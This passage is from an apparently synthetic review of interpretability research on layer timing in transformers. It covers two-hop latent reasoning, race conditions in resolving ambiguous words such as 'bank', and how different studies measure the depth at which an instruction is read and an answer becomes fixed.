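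*Back Attention* (2025) found a related division in a 32-layer model, where layers 7 to 20 mostly supplied general information about an entity and layers 20 to 31 combined that information with a relation, such as "spouse", to produce an answer. When the model failed two-step questions, it extracted the bridge entity's information at about layer 28. That left only the last few layers for the second step, and the model tended to answer with the bridge entity. In the example, it would say "John Lennon" instead of "Yoko Ono". The paper describes this as partial agreement with Biran and colleagues.

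Training may determine which facts the deeper layers hold. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models combine facts reliably when the second step ("hop") resembles second steps in their training data, but fail when it doesn't, even if they have learned both facts. One possible reason is that training on two-step questions leads a model to store the second fact in deeper layers as well, while facts that appeared only on their own in training stay in the shallow layers.

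Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested timing more directly by choosing the depth at which the bridge appeared. A question might ask for the head of state of "the country of citizenship of" some person. Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of that description with one from a neutral sentence that named the country. Inserting it anywhere from layer 2 to layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, or from layer 6 to layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34%, so the insertion achieved most of the gain that naming it did. Inserting the same information in late layers did not help.

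Shi varied the depth while keeping the information the same, whereas Biran and colleagues could only compare the depths that happened to occur in successes and failures. Shi's result is therefore stronger evidence that the right conclusion can arrive too late. The cut-off was gradual. In Qwen2.5-7B, later tokens kept reading the description until about layer 24 of 28, so a bridge that appears partway through the reading can still inform the rest of it.

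Shi also found similar-looking failures with a different cause. After fine-tuning (further training) on a new fact, such as a person's change of citizenship to Japan, models could repeat the fact almost perfectly. Yet they correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that depended on it, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. In Qwen2.5-7B, the state at the end of "the country of citizenship of" that person was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of questions, even at layer 24. In most cases, the new country was missing where the second step needed it, so giving that step more layers would not have helped.

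When Shi inserted the new country's state there, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a fill-in version of these questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old country's state or an unrelated country's state gave at most 20%, which shows that the content of the inserted state mattered, and not just the disturbance.

### Whether harder questions use more layers

If a model works through a question one step at a time, questions with more steps should make more use of the deeper layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 models. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier tokens of a text and measured how much this changed the processing of later tokens. They then summarised the results in a depth score:

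$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$. In a hypothetical three-layer model with effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (3 + 4 + 3) / 6, or about 1.7. If the effects were 1, 2 and 3, the score would be about 2.3, because skipping deeper layers would have larger effects.

The score did not rise with the number of steps in MQuAKE questions or with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The test used only 20 examples at each level. In Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the layers mattered for predicting the next token, but skipping those layers at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens.

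This result partly supports the concern about timing, because a model that follows a fixed schedule uses no extra layers to reach a difficult conclusion. If the pattern also holds for system prompts, later tokens would make little use of anything the second half of the layers computes about a rule.

The same result also casts doubt on whether models solve these questions in sequence. Csordás and colleagues see no sign that models use the result of the first step in the second. Liu and colleagues examined two-step questions that Llama 3-8B answered correctly and for which both the bridge and the final answer were readable. In 37% of these cases, the final answer was readable before the bridge, although on average the bridge came first. For four-step questions the share was 70%. In such cases, a late bridge may do no harm because the model has another route to the answer.

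A transformer does not have to follow a fixed schedule. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, the models used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly failed to produce this change, so the schedule may be set during the original training.

### Newer models without written reasoning

The difficulty arises mainly when a model has to answer at once, without writing down the answer to the first step. Testing how well models do this requires questions that they can't answer from memory or by association. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. How a model learned a fact therefore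 affects whether it can use that fact in a second step.

Model size and training also matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models directly for a person's birth year, which they could find only through another person. Models that scored at least 99% on the one-step version mostly stayed near random guessing on the two-step version. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

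The largest commercial models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then name element 86, radon, without writing anything first. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts and made sure that guessing common answers would succeed less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

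The Gemini figures are slightly uncertain because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong, and estimated a chance of just under 10% that undisclosed reasoning had greatly inflated the results.

Gemini also did better with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, the model scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions. Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to process the question, but no extra layers. The improvement therefore suggests that some failures came from weak or slow recall, which extra parallel processing could help, rather than from a strict shortage of layers.

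Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models could answer at that rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They think that much reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction.

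In September 2026, Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten questions. One group asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one whose name a capital city's airport bears. The easiest version named the capital, and each harder version replaced a name with a description, which added a step:

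| What the question names | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, on which the capital lies | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, through which the river flows | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. One possible reason is Astra's looped design, which runs layers more than once and may give it repeated access to facts stored in early layers.

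All these tests require a model to recall facts, whereas a system prompt or a retrieved caveat is already in the text. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables listing the possible answers to each step. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Recall therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty, and a model may combine pieces of a prompt more easily than recalled facts. But looking up an entry in a table requires only matching identical words. To apply a rule about doses to a question about "how much to take", the model also has to recognise that "how much to take" means the dose.

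## An ambiguous word resolved after the question has read it

A model can also use a conclusion before it has finished working it out, even when the prompt contains everything it needs. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2025) starts from a short story in which John goes fishing and walks over to the bank. Asked whether he can make an ATM transaction there, a model may say yes, although the answer should be no because this bank is the side of a river.

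They explain such errors with the LLM Race Conditions Hypothesis, which makes two claims:

1. The question's tokens take in the deciding context only during a critical window.
2. The model fails because the key word, here "bank", does not yet have the right meaning during that window.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the question's tokens in a 42-layer model attend to "bank" in layers 10 to 20. There, the state of "bank" still mixes the two meanings, and "ATM" fits the financial one, so the answer shifts towards yes. At layer 24, the state of "bank" resolves to the river meaning. The question's tokens can still attend to the resolved state in deeper layers, but by then they have stopped taking in context and are only refining the answer.

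In electronics, a race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two signals arrives first. The name is a little misleading for a transformer, because its timing is fixed.

The model could also wrongly answer yes because the river meaning was missing or outweighed. The experiments have to show that the river meaning was present, that it appeared after the window, and that making it appear earlier would have changed the answer.

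### The test questions

The researchers built three datasets, of 120, 741 and 240 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Each prompt has a key word or name, a cue that determines how to understand it, and a question that depends on it. In John's story the cue is the fishing trip. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. This also limits how much a model can gain by favouring "yes", because answering "yes" to both questions fails any pair whose correct answers differ.

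The facts dataset is closer to an instruction than the bank example is. In it, the model reads that a capital city has been renamed and then gets a question that depends on the new name. To answer correctly, it must set aside what it learned in training, as it would if a system prompt gave a shop's changed opening hours.

The main model was Gemma-2-9B, which Google released in 2024, and it scored close to the maximum on the plain prompts. To produce enough errors to study, the researchers added up to five distractor sentences, which make the relevant context harder to use. They ran the detailed tests on versions where the model got 50%, 49% and 85% of the pairs right in the three datasets. These prompts are therefore stress tests, and their error rates are weak evidence of how often a model misreads a word in ordinary use.

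An ambiguous word also differs from a general rule such as the ban on naming doses, which the model can connect to the question only at later tokens. The cue comes before "bank", so the model can work out the word's meaning at that token without using the question. The word is more like "the above" in the pharmacy's returns policy, whose meaning the model can also work out from the earlier text alone.

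### Where the window closes

Lepori and colleagues looked for the end of the critical window in three ways. They first found that the question's tokens attend most strongly to the key word in the middle layers. High attention doesn't prove that the information affects the answer, so they also measured when the answer becomes readable and when cutting off the context stops making a difference.

For the second measurement they applied the logit lens to the final token of the question. At each layer they took the score for "yes" minus the score for "no":

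$$\text{log-odds}(h^{\ell}) = \left(W_U^{\text{yes}} - W_U^{\text{no}}\right) h^{\ell}$$

A layer may favour "yes" whatever the question is, so the raw number can mislead. The researchers therefore took all the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and compared the ones the model got right, $D^{+}$, with the ones it got wrong, $D^{-}$:

$$\text{diff}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{D^{+}} \text{log-odds}(h^{\ell}) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{D^{-}} \text{log-odds}(h^{\ell})$$

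If layer 10 gives an average of 1.5 in both groups, it leans towards "yes", but the difference is 0, so successes and failures don't yet differ. If layer 25 gives 3 in the first group and −1 in the second, the difference is 4. The researchers did the same for questions whose answer was "no". In Gemma-2-9B, successes and failures looked alike until the middle of the network and then separated clearly. They put the end of the window at layer 20 of 42, or shortly after.

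The third measurement avoids the logit lens's tendency to show an answer too late. The researchers blocked attention to either the cue or the distractors, five layers at a time. Blocking the cue lowered accuracy and blocking the distractors raised it, but only in the first half of the layers. Context that moved between tokens after the halfway point no longer affected the answer. Blocking five layers at a time can't place the boundary at a single layer, but the result agrees with the lens.

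Earlier work on other models had found a similar boundary. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of countries. When they replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" in a shallow layer, the models answered "Paris", but the same replacement in roughly the top third of the layers left the answer as "Rome". They also froze all the earlier tokens at a certain layer, so every layer above it had to use those unfinished states. On the capitals questions, freezing from about halfway up did almost no harm.

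The boundary was different in their other tasks. On SQuAD, where the model has to copy an answer out of a paragraph, one of the three models, Mistral-7B, returned to its normal accuracy only when the researchers left the earlier tokens' states intact up to layer 30. On sums of single-digit numbers, scrambling those states was harmless only in the top 10% of the layers. The "halfway up" result therefore applies to short questions with one decisive word. A model could keep using a long instruction in later layers if several of its words matter.

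### Where "bank" gets its meaning

The second claim is about the key word itself. The researchers used a Patchscope to find out what the state of "bank" contained at every second layer. They asked the model to tell them about "X X X", inserted the state into that prompt, started the reply with a lead-in to what the word refers to in this context, and let the model continue for 15 tokens. A second language model then judged which meaning the description matched.

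*Racing Thoughts* plots the results cumulatively, so a question pair counts as resolved at layer 20 if the right meanings appeared at layer 20 or any earlier layer. As the hypothesis predicts, distractors shifted the whole curve to the right. The model still found the right meaning for many words, but at later layers, which left fewer layers in which the question could use it.

A second comparison fits the timing explanation less well. Among the prompts with distractors, the pairs the model got wrong had a lower curve overall than those it got right. Some words in the failed pairs did not take on the right meaning at any layer, so a change of timing alone could not have helped.

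A cumulative curve also tends to make words look resolved too soon, because it can only rise, so a description that is correct by chance in a shallow layer counts for all the layers above it. The Patchscope's second run can add to this error. If so, more words may have been resolved late or not at all than the curves suggest.

### Putting the meaning in earlier

To test cause and effect, the researchers changed the state of the key word and checked whether the model then answered both questions of a pair correctly.

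| Intervention | What replaces the state of "bank" | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-patching | The state from the same layer of a prompt without distractors | Rises on all three datasets |
| Back-patching | The state from a deeper layer of the same prompt | Rises on all three datasets |
| Frozen back-patching | The same deep state, held fixed in every layer up to the one it came from | Rises about as much as with ordinary back-patching |
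| Noise | The word's own state with small random changes | Rises slightly |

Cross-patching shows that the key word's state is part of the problem. Replacing that state with a clean one corrects some of the answers, even though the question's tokens can still attend to the distractors. But the clean state comes from a different prompt, so the replacement would work whether the right meaning was late or missing in the original run.

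Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues introduced for two-step questions, copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one within the same prompt. Lepori and colleagues copied states from the upper half of the layers into the lower half. The copied states therefore came from layers at or above the point where the window appears to close, and went into layers where the question could still use them. If this corrects the answer, the model seems to have already had the right meaning, but in layers too late for the question to use it.

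But ordinary back-patching also adds computation. If the researchers copy the state of "bank" from layer 30 into layer 8, layers 9 to 30 process it again, and this second pass could resolve the ambiguity if the copied state still partly encoded the financial meaning.

Frozen back-patching removes the second pass. It puts the layer-30 state into every layer from 8 to 30, overwriting anything those layers would have added. When a question token reads "bank" at layer 12, it gets exactly what the original run had produced by layer 30. Only the layer at which the question can first read that state has changed. If the half-financial state were the problem, freezing it should fail.

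The frozen version produced gains similar to the ordinary one's on Gemma-2-9B. This is the best evidence in the study for lateness because it directly addresses the main weakness of back-patching. The researchers also repeated their experiments on Llama-2-13B and Gemma-2-2B.

Freezing also deletes the shallow states of "bank", including any financial meaning they held. The repair may work because the river meaning arrives early, or because the competing financial meaning is gone. If the second explanation is right, the original failure happened partly because the financial meaning outweighed the river meaning, and not only because the river meaning arrived late. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding the river meaning to the shallow states without deleting anything.

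### How much the layer search adds

The researchers tried every second layer as both a source and a destination, which gives roughly 120 combinations for Gemma-2-9B. They counted a question pair as repaired if any single combination fixed both questions, so a patch that just pushed the model towards "no" would usually fail. Trying so many combinations still inflates the result, as it did for two-step questions.

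An appendix to *Racing Thoughts* acknowledges that the reported gain of more than 30% depends on a separate layer search for each question. No single pair of layers reaches it. A gain that large was possible only on the two harder datasets, because accuracy on the third was already 85%.

The noise control tests how much of the gains luck could explain. It helped far less than back-patching, even though it had more attempts per question pair (about 210). But the noise was weak, typically 1% or 5% of the value it changed, whereas back-patching replaces the whole state with one from a distant layer. A stronger control would insert a state that is equally out of place in the layer but lacks the right content.

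Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, used such a control in a small test on two-step questions about days of the week. The patch copied the last token's state from a deeper layer into a shallower one. The control inserted the state from another prompt with a different answer. Serval tried 78 layer pairs on one set of questions, chose the best two, and tested them again. The table gives the accuracy with the patch minus the accuracy with the control, in percentage points:

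| Run | Layer 16 into layer 13 | Layer 19 into layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 questions | +7.7 | +1.4 |
| Second run, 420 questions | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Third run, the original 210 questions | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Third run, 420 new questions | +8.6 | −1.0 |

With the layers fixed in advance and a demanding control, the best gains were under 9 points, and the layers that produced them changed between runs. Even these gains may overstate the effect, because the control used a state from a prompt with a different answer, which might push the model towards that answer and lower the control's score. Serval concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where a model computes the second step. The test concerns a different token and a different task, so it doesn't contradict the result for "bank", but it suggests that a substantial part of any gain found by searching layers for each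 question could come from the search.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) offers more support for back-patching. It studies models that accept both images and text, and copies deep states of the image's tokens into shallower layers. To control for the extra computation, it does the same with equivalent text prompts. In most settings, back-patching helped more with images than with text for more than half of the layer choices, so extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain. The exception was factual recall in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, where back-patching the images helped very little and the text control did better more than half the time.

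No other group appears to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of the experiments on ambiguous words. An experiment would resolve most of the doubts about the search if it used frozen back-patching with a deep-layer state from a different prompt as the control, and chose the layers on one half of the questions and tested them on the other.

### Similar errors with other causes

A model can also form a good representation of something in its prompt and then not use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) asked models to predict the next word in a sequence produced by a random walk, in which each word leads only to certain others. The sequence was either the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model could continue it immediately, or part of the user's message, so a few special tokens came before the model could reply.

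Models did much worse after the wait, even though their internal representations were at least as good in that condition. This suggests that they had learned the pattern from the user's message just as well. Longer sequences didn't solve the problem.

This could be another case of lateness. When the model continues the sequence immediately, the last word's own deep layers can use the pattern. After the wait, a later token has to retrieve the pattern from earlier tokens, and its shallow layers would be unable to access a pattern that exists only in those tokens' deep layers. But the representations might also be available in time but unused when the model answers. Measuring representation quality can't distinguish between these explanations, so the interventions on "bank" are more informative.

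Mozer and colleagues present a 2025 conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash as an everyday example of the race condition. Fred takes the day off, gets out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. The user asks whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, and the model advises against sandals, especially at a river bank. The user then asks whether this bank is likely to have an ATM. The model replies that it is highly likely and that most banks have one, particularly those near good fishing water.

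They attribute the second reply to the layer at which the model resolves the meaning of "bank". But the model had already written "river bank" in its first reply, so later tokens could attend to those words from the first layer onward.

Lateness is therefore a weaker explanation for Fred's ATM than for John's. The association between banks and ATMs may have outweighed the river context, or the model may not have connected "this bank" with the one it had just described. The mention of fishing water in the second reply suggests that the context had some effect. One conversation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, especially as the model sometimes answered the same question correctly.

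### Newer and deeper models

Mozer and colleagues say in a footnote that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to this error. They still regard it as evidence of a fundamental limitation in the architecture, and argue that if a model fails at a chain of just two inferences, worse failures in long conversations with several participants should not be surprising. The limitation is real, but that doesn't establish how often it matters. Without distractors, Gemma-2-9B made few mistakes even on a two-step chain.

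Extra layers alone probably don't explain the improvement. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of a deep Qwen model from those of a shallower, separately trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 10 of 20 would correspond to layer 20 of 40. The deeper model seemed to spread the same computation over more steps. If this holds for ambiguous words, doubling the number of layers means that "bank" is resolved twice as deep and the window also ends twice as deep, so a meaning that came too late in the small model still comes too late in the large one.

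A model can avoid the error by resolving "bank" in a smaller fraction of its layers, or by letting the question's tokens keep taking in context in later layers. It may also not need the state of "bank", since the question's tokens can attend directly to "fishing" and the model can use it to infer that the bank is a riverbank, which has no ATM.

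## The depth at which an instruction stops being read and an answer becomes fixed

In the experiments on "bank", cutting off the context no longer affected the answer from about layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers onward. If a model had a single such depth for all tasks, it would be easy to tell whether an instruction came too late. Several groups have looked for this depth, but they have measured different things under similar names.

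### Swapping an instruction's key word

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, tested three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts that contain everything needed for the answer and differ only in the key word of the instruction:

| Task | Content of the prompt | Key word and answer | Other key word and answer |
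|---|---|---|---|
| Key–value | glyph: sigma; fruit: orange | "glyph" gives "sigma" | "fruit" gives "orange" |
| Quote attribution | Jack suggests the park, Ben the river | "park" gives "jack" | "river" gives "ben" |
| Letter selection | The word "moonlight" | "first" gives "m" | "last" gives "t" |

They also chained the tasks into two-step versions. In one, Ava wants to go to the mall and Omar to the beach, and a list shows that Ava has a cat and Omar has a dog. The model has to name the pet of whoever chose a given place, so the answer is "cat" for the mall and "dog" for the beach.

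The test is a form of activation patching. The model runs on the prompt that asks for the glyph, but at one layer the researchers replace the state of "glyph" with the state of "fruit" from the same layer of the other prompt. If the model then answers "orange" instead of "sigma", the answer has flipped. Over $N$ prompts, the flip rate at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{FlipRate}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_n^{(\ell)} = y_n^{S}\right]$$

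Here $\hat{y}_n^{(\ell)}$ is the answer after the swap, $y_n^{S}$ is the answer to the prompt that supplied the new state, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

To reduce each curve to a single layer, the researchers fitted a step to it, with one constant flip rate up to layer $k$ and another above it. They chose the $k$ that minimises the squared error:

$$\sum_{\ell \le k}\left(f_\ell - \bar{f}_{\le k}\right)^2 + \sum_{\ell > k}\left(f_\ell - \bar{f}_{> k}\right)^2$$

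In this formula, $f_\ell$ is the flip rate at layer $\ell$, and the barred terms are its averages on either side of the step. Each side must contain at least two layers. They call layer $k$ the instruction onset, because they think the model stops reading the instruction there and begins to carry it out.

In every task and model, swapping the key word often changed the answer at layers up to the onset and rarely did at later layers. The onset layer varies between tasks and models, and the paper shows it only on charts. It was about the same in the two-step tasks as in the simple ones, so Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that extra steps don't delay the point at which the model has taken in the instruction.

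A step fit always returns one layer, even if the change is gradual. If an eight-layer model has a flip rate of 0.9 in layers 1 to 4 and 0 in layers 5 to 8, the fit puts the onset at layer 4. If the flip rate instead falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.1, the fit still gives layer 4, even though the swap works 30% of the time at layer 6. The two-step curves taper off after the onset, so the fit could have missed a modest delay.

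### What the onset leaves open

The onset marks the depth at which the answer stops depending on the key word's own state, but the answer may not be fixed by then. In these prompts, a request for a one-word answer follows the key word, and attention can copy the key word's information into the request's tokens. Once it has, a swap at the key word is too late to affect those tokens, even if the model hasn't retrieved anything yet.

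A further test on the 8B model supports this reading. Pola and Balasubramanian swapped the state of the prompt's last token, from which the model produces its answer. The swaps had almost no effect before the onset and began to flip answers only shortly after it. So at the onset, the instruction had left the key word, but the last token's state did not yet determine the answer.

The last-token swaps never flipped as many answers as the key-word swaps, which the researchers interpret as a weaker influence. That is odd, because the next word depends only on the last token's output from the top layer, so swapping that output should always flip the answer. The lower peak may come from some detail of the setup.

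The flip rate also can't show what the swapped state contained. The content comes before the instruction, so by the middle layers the state of "fruit" may already include "orange". A successful swap could then transfer the answer itself rather than an instruction to look it up. A system prompt's tokens come before the question and can't hold its answer, so their onset might be at a different depth.

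The negative control doesn't settle this. It swapped the states of content words instead of the key word's state, and the answer never changed. But in the example prompts, the content words come before the key word and cannot attend to it, so their states are the same in both runs and the swap replaced each state with itself.

Another possible reason the onset doesn't move in two-step tasks is that the two prompts differ only in the word that determines the first step. The onset marks when information about that choice has left the key word's position, so the second step can happen later without changing the onset.

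Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found a boundary that moves. Their stories connect people through chains of family relations, and the model must complete sentences such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". The researchers swapped the state of one relation word at each layer. When the chains were longer, the models generally began passing that word's information to other tokens at an earlier layer, and took more layers to do so. These tests used at most 30 stories per setting, but they suggest that the boundary may be fixed only in very short tasks. They also partly contradict Csordás and colleagues, who found no link between a question's difficulty and the depth a model uses.

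### The type of answer comes before the answer

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used prompts such as "The capital of France is" to separate the instruction from the answer. "Capital of" is the relation, which determines what to look up, and France is the entity. The eight types of prompt also covered past tenses, opposites and chemical symbols.

Agarwal replaced the last token's state with one from another prompt, such as "The official language of Japan is". The answer then shows what the new state contained:

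- "Paris" means that the swap had no effect.
- "French" means that the state carried only the relation, which the model applied to France.
- "Japanese" means that the state carried a finished answer.

Answers like "French" were most common in the middle layers, and answers like "Japanese" were most common in the late layers. At the layer where the relation transferred best, 79–86% of answers were like "French" and at most 11% were like "Japanese", depending on the model.

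Agarwal also ran swaps that changed only the relation or only the entity. In the table, each takes effect at the first tested layer where more than 40% of swaps succeed, provided that the next tested layer also passes:

| Model (layers) | Relation takes effect | Specific answer takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36) | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 (32) | 14 | 24 |

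The relation came first in every model at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the layer at which it took effect is less certain. In Llama-3-8B, it took effect at layer 4 with a 20% threshold and at layer 14 with a 50% threshold.

In another of Agarwal's tests, which closely resembles the key-word swap, replacing the state of "France" changed the answer in 90–100% of cases in the early and middle layers but only 2–4% in the late ones. In Llama-3-8B, swaps at the last token became more effective than swaps at the country token between layers 20 and 22. The information about France was available from the start but reached the last token late.

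If an instruction to decline works like a relation, it may need to reach the last token well before the specific answer does. But this limit is not strict, since Agarwal still changed the answer in 41–76% of cases by adding a direction for a different relation to late layers. The relation failed to change the answer in late layers only when a competing answer was present, which fits the signal being outweighed better than it arriving too late.

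In the last layers, even a state from an unrelated prompt could replace the answer, in as many as 92–97% of cases depending on the model. Near the top of the stack, the last token's state almost completely determines the next word, so replacing the whole state will change even a settled answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the answer was still undecided, and no commitment depth exists for this intervention.

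### When the ranking settles and when the probability rises

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D at each layer, without changing the models' states. The hard decision layer is the one where the model's eventual choice rises furthest in the average ranking.

Llama-3.1-8B stopped reading the instruction and fixed its answer at layer 18 of 32 on three question sets and at layer 23 on the fourth. The other models did so at 62–80% of their depth. Fine-tuning Llama and Qwen on similar questions barely changed the depth at which this happened.

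Layers after the hard decision layer still improved accuracy. On one question set, Llama's accuracy under the lens rose from 28% to 59% around that layer, and then to 74% by the top layer. The later gain also depended on how the options were labelled. Qwen gained only 2 percentage points after its hard decision layer when the labels were A to D, but 20 when they were Roman numerals.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, place the decisive change much later in the same Llama model. They used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct answer while models reasoned in writing. In 12 of 14 settings, more than 80% of the increase came in the last 13% of the layers, or about the last four.

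The two results are compatible because a ranking compares the answer with three other letters, while a probability compares it with the whole vocabulary. If $x$ is the answer's logit minus the combined score of all other tokens, then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}, \qquad x = z_{\text{answer}} - \log \sum_{v \ne \text{answer}} e^{z_v}$$

Suppose $x$ rises steadily over four layers, from −6 to −3, 0 and 3. The answer's probability goes from 0.2% to 5%, 50% and 95%. Nearly all of the increase comes in the last two layers, although the answer may have ranked above the other options all along.

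Li and colleagues also removed the answer token's direction from the last token's state at four depths and counted how often answers flipped between correct and wrong. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the effect on a planning task peaked at 86% of the depth, where 55% of answers flipped. On mathematics questions, it peaked at half the depth, where 40% flipped. These figures are rough, because each setting had only 20 questions and the researchers reported the most effective of four removal strengths. Still, they don't suggest that every answer becomes fixed at the same layer in this model.

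### Early guesses that later layers replace

Lincroft and colleagues caution that a word the logit lens ranks first at one layer can be replaced later. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that roughly 60–80% of the top guesses in early layers are replaced. Most of these guesses are very common words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the first layer's top guesses, but only about a third of the final ones.

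When the guess changes from "the" at the first layer to "Paris" at a later one, the model has hardly reversed a decision, because the first layer has taken in little of the context. The tuned lens may also contribute to the pattern, because common words are its best guess when a state contains little information. Gupta and colleagues tested the lens for such effects and concluded that the guesses do reflect the content of the early layers.

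Their experiment with fixed answer options is more informative about when an answer becomes fixed. They took the last token's state from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it at the same layer of a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the state in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it beyond a transition near the middle. The model had therefore fixed the set of possible answers by that depth, though its top choice within the set kept changing in later layers. This agrees with Agarwal's finding that the type of answer comes first.

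The depth also varies from word to word. For a 12-layer model, *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the first layer at which the tuned lens ranks the correct next word highest. Any given layer was that first layer for at most 6.2% of the 204,800 tokens, and for 53% the correct word never ranked highest. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" ranked highest from the first layer, but in another example "moon" overtook "planet" only in the second-to-last layer.

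Late layers can make an answer worse, too. In the family stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step chains in its middle layers and fell to 10% at the top, where it often predicted a blank line. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because the prompts lacked the model's chat format. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to trace a similar loss in letter-counting tasks, where later layers suppress a correct answer.

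A model may also need its last layers to output a good candidate answer that appeared earlier. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) studies how small models write rhyming couplets. In Gemma 2 2B, rhyme words appeared at layer 14 and persisted through layer 25, the last layer. When the researchers skipped layers 22 to 25, none of ten couplets rhymed. However, skipping the final layers could damage almost any output, so this doesn't show that the model chose the rhyme in those layers.

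### Whether one commitment depth exists

Some researchers measure commitment across generated tokens instead of layers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had Qwen3-4B write a few lines before giving a verdict. At each token $t$ they compared the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text so far})$$

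The model counts as committed once $\delta_t$ favours its eventual verdict by at least 2, a probability of 88%, and the preference never switches again. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. But changing the model's states to shift $\delta_t$ didn't reliably change the verdict.

| Study | Intervention | Token position | Where commitment appears | What "commitment" means |
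|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pola and Balasubramanian | Replace the key word's state | Key word | Varies by task and model | The model no longer needs the word's own state |
| Agarwal, relation | Replace the state with one for another relation | Last token | Layer 10 of 32 (Llama-3-8B) | The state controls the type of answer |
| Agarwal, entity | Replace the state with one for another entity | Last token | Layer 20 of 32 (Llama-3-8B) | The state controls the specific answer |
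| Gupta and colleagues | Insert a state from another task | Last token | Near the middle | The set of possible answers is fixed |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | None (logit lens) | Last token | Usually layer 18 of 32 (Llama-3.1-8B) | The ranking of the options settles |
| Li and colleagues | None for this measure (logit lens) | End of each reasoning step | Mostly the last 13% of layers (Llama 3.1 8B) | The answer becomes probable |
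| Zhang and colleagues | None (compare verdict probabilities) | Every token before the verdict | 17–31 tokens before the verdict | The preference no longer switches |

No single commitment depth fits these results. Even among closely related Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the depth ranges from about a third of the way through the layers to the last few, depending on the measure.

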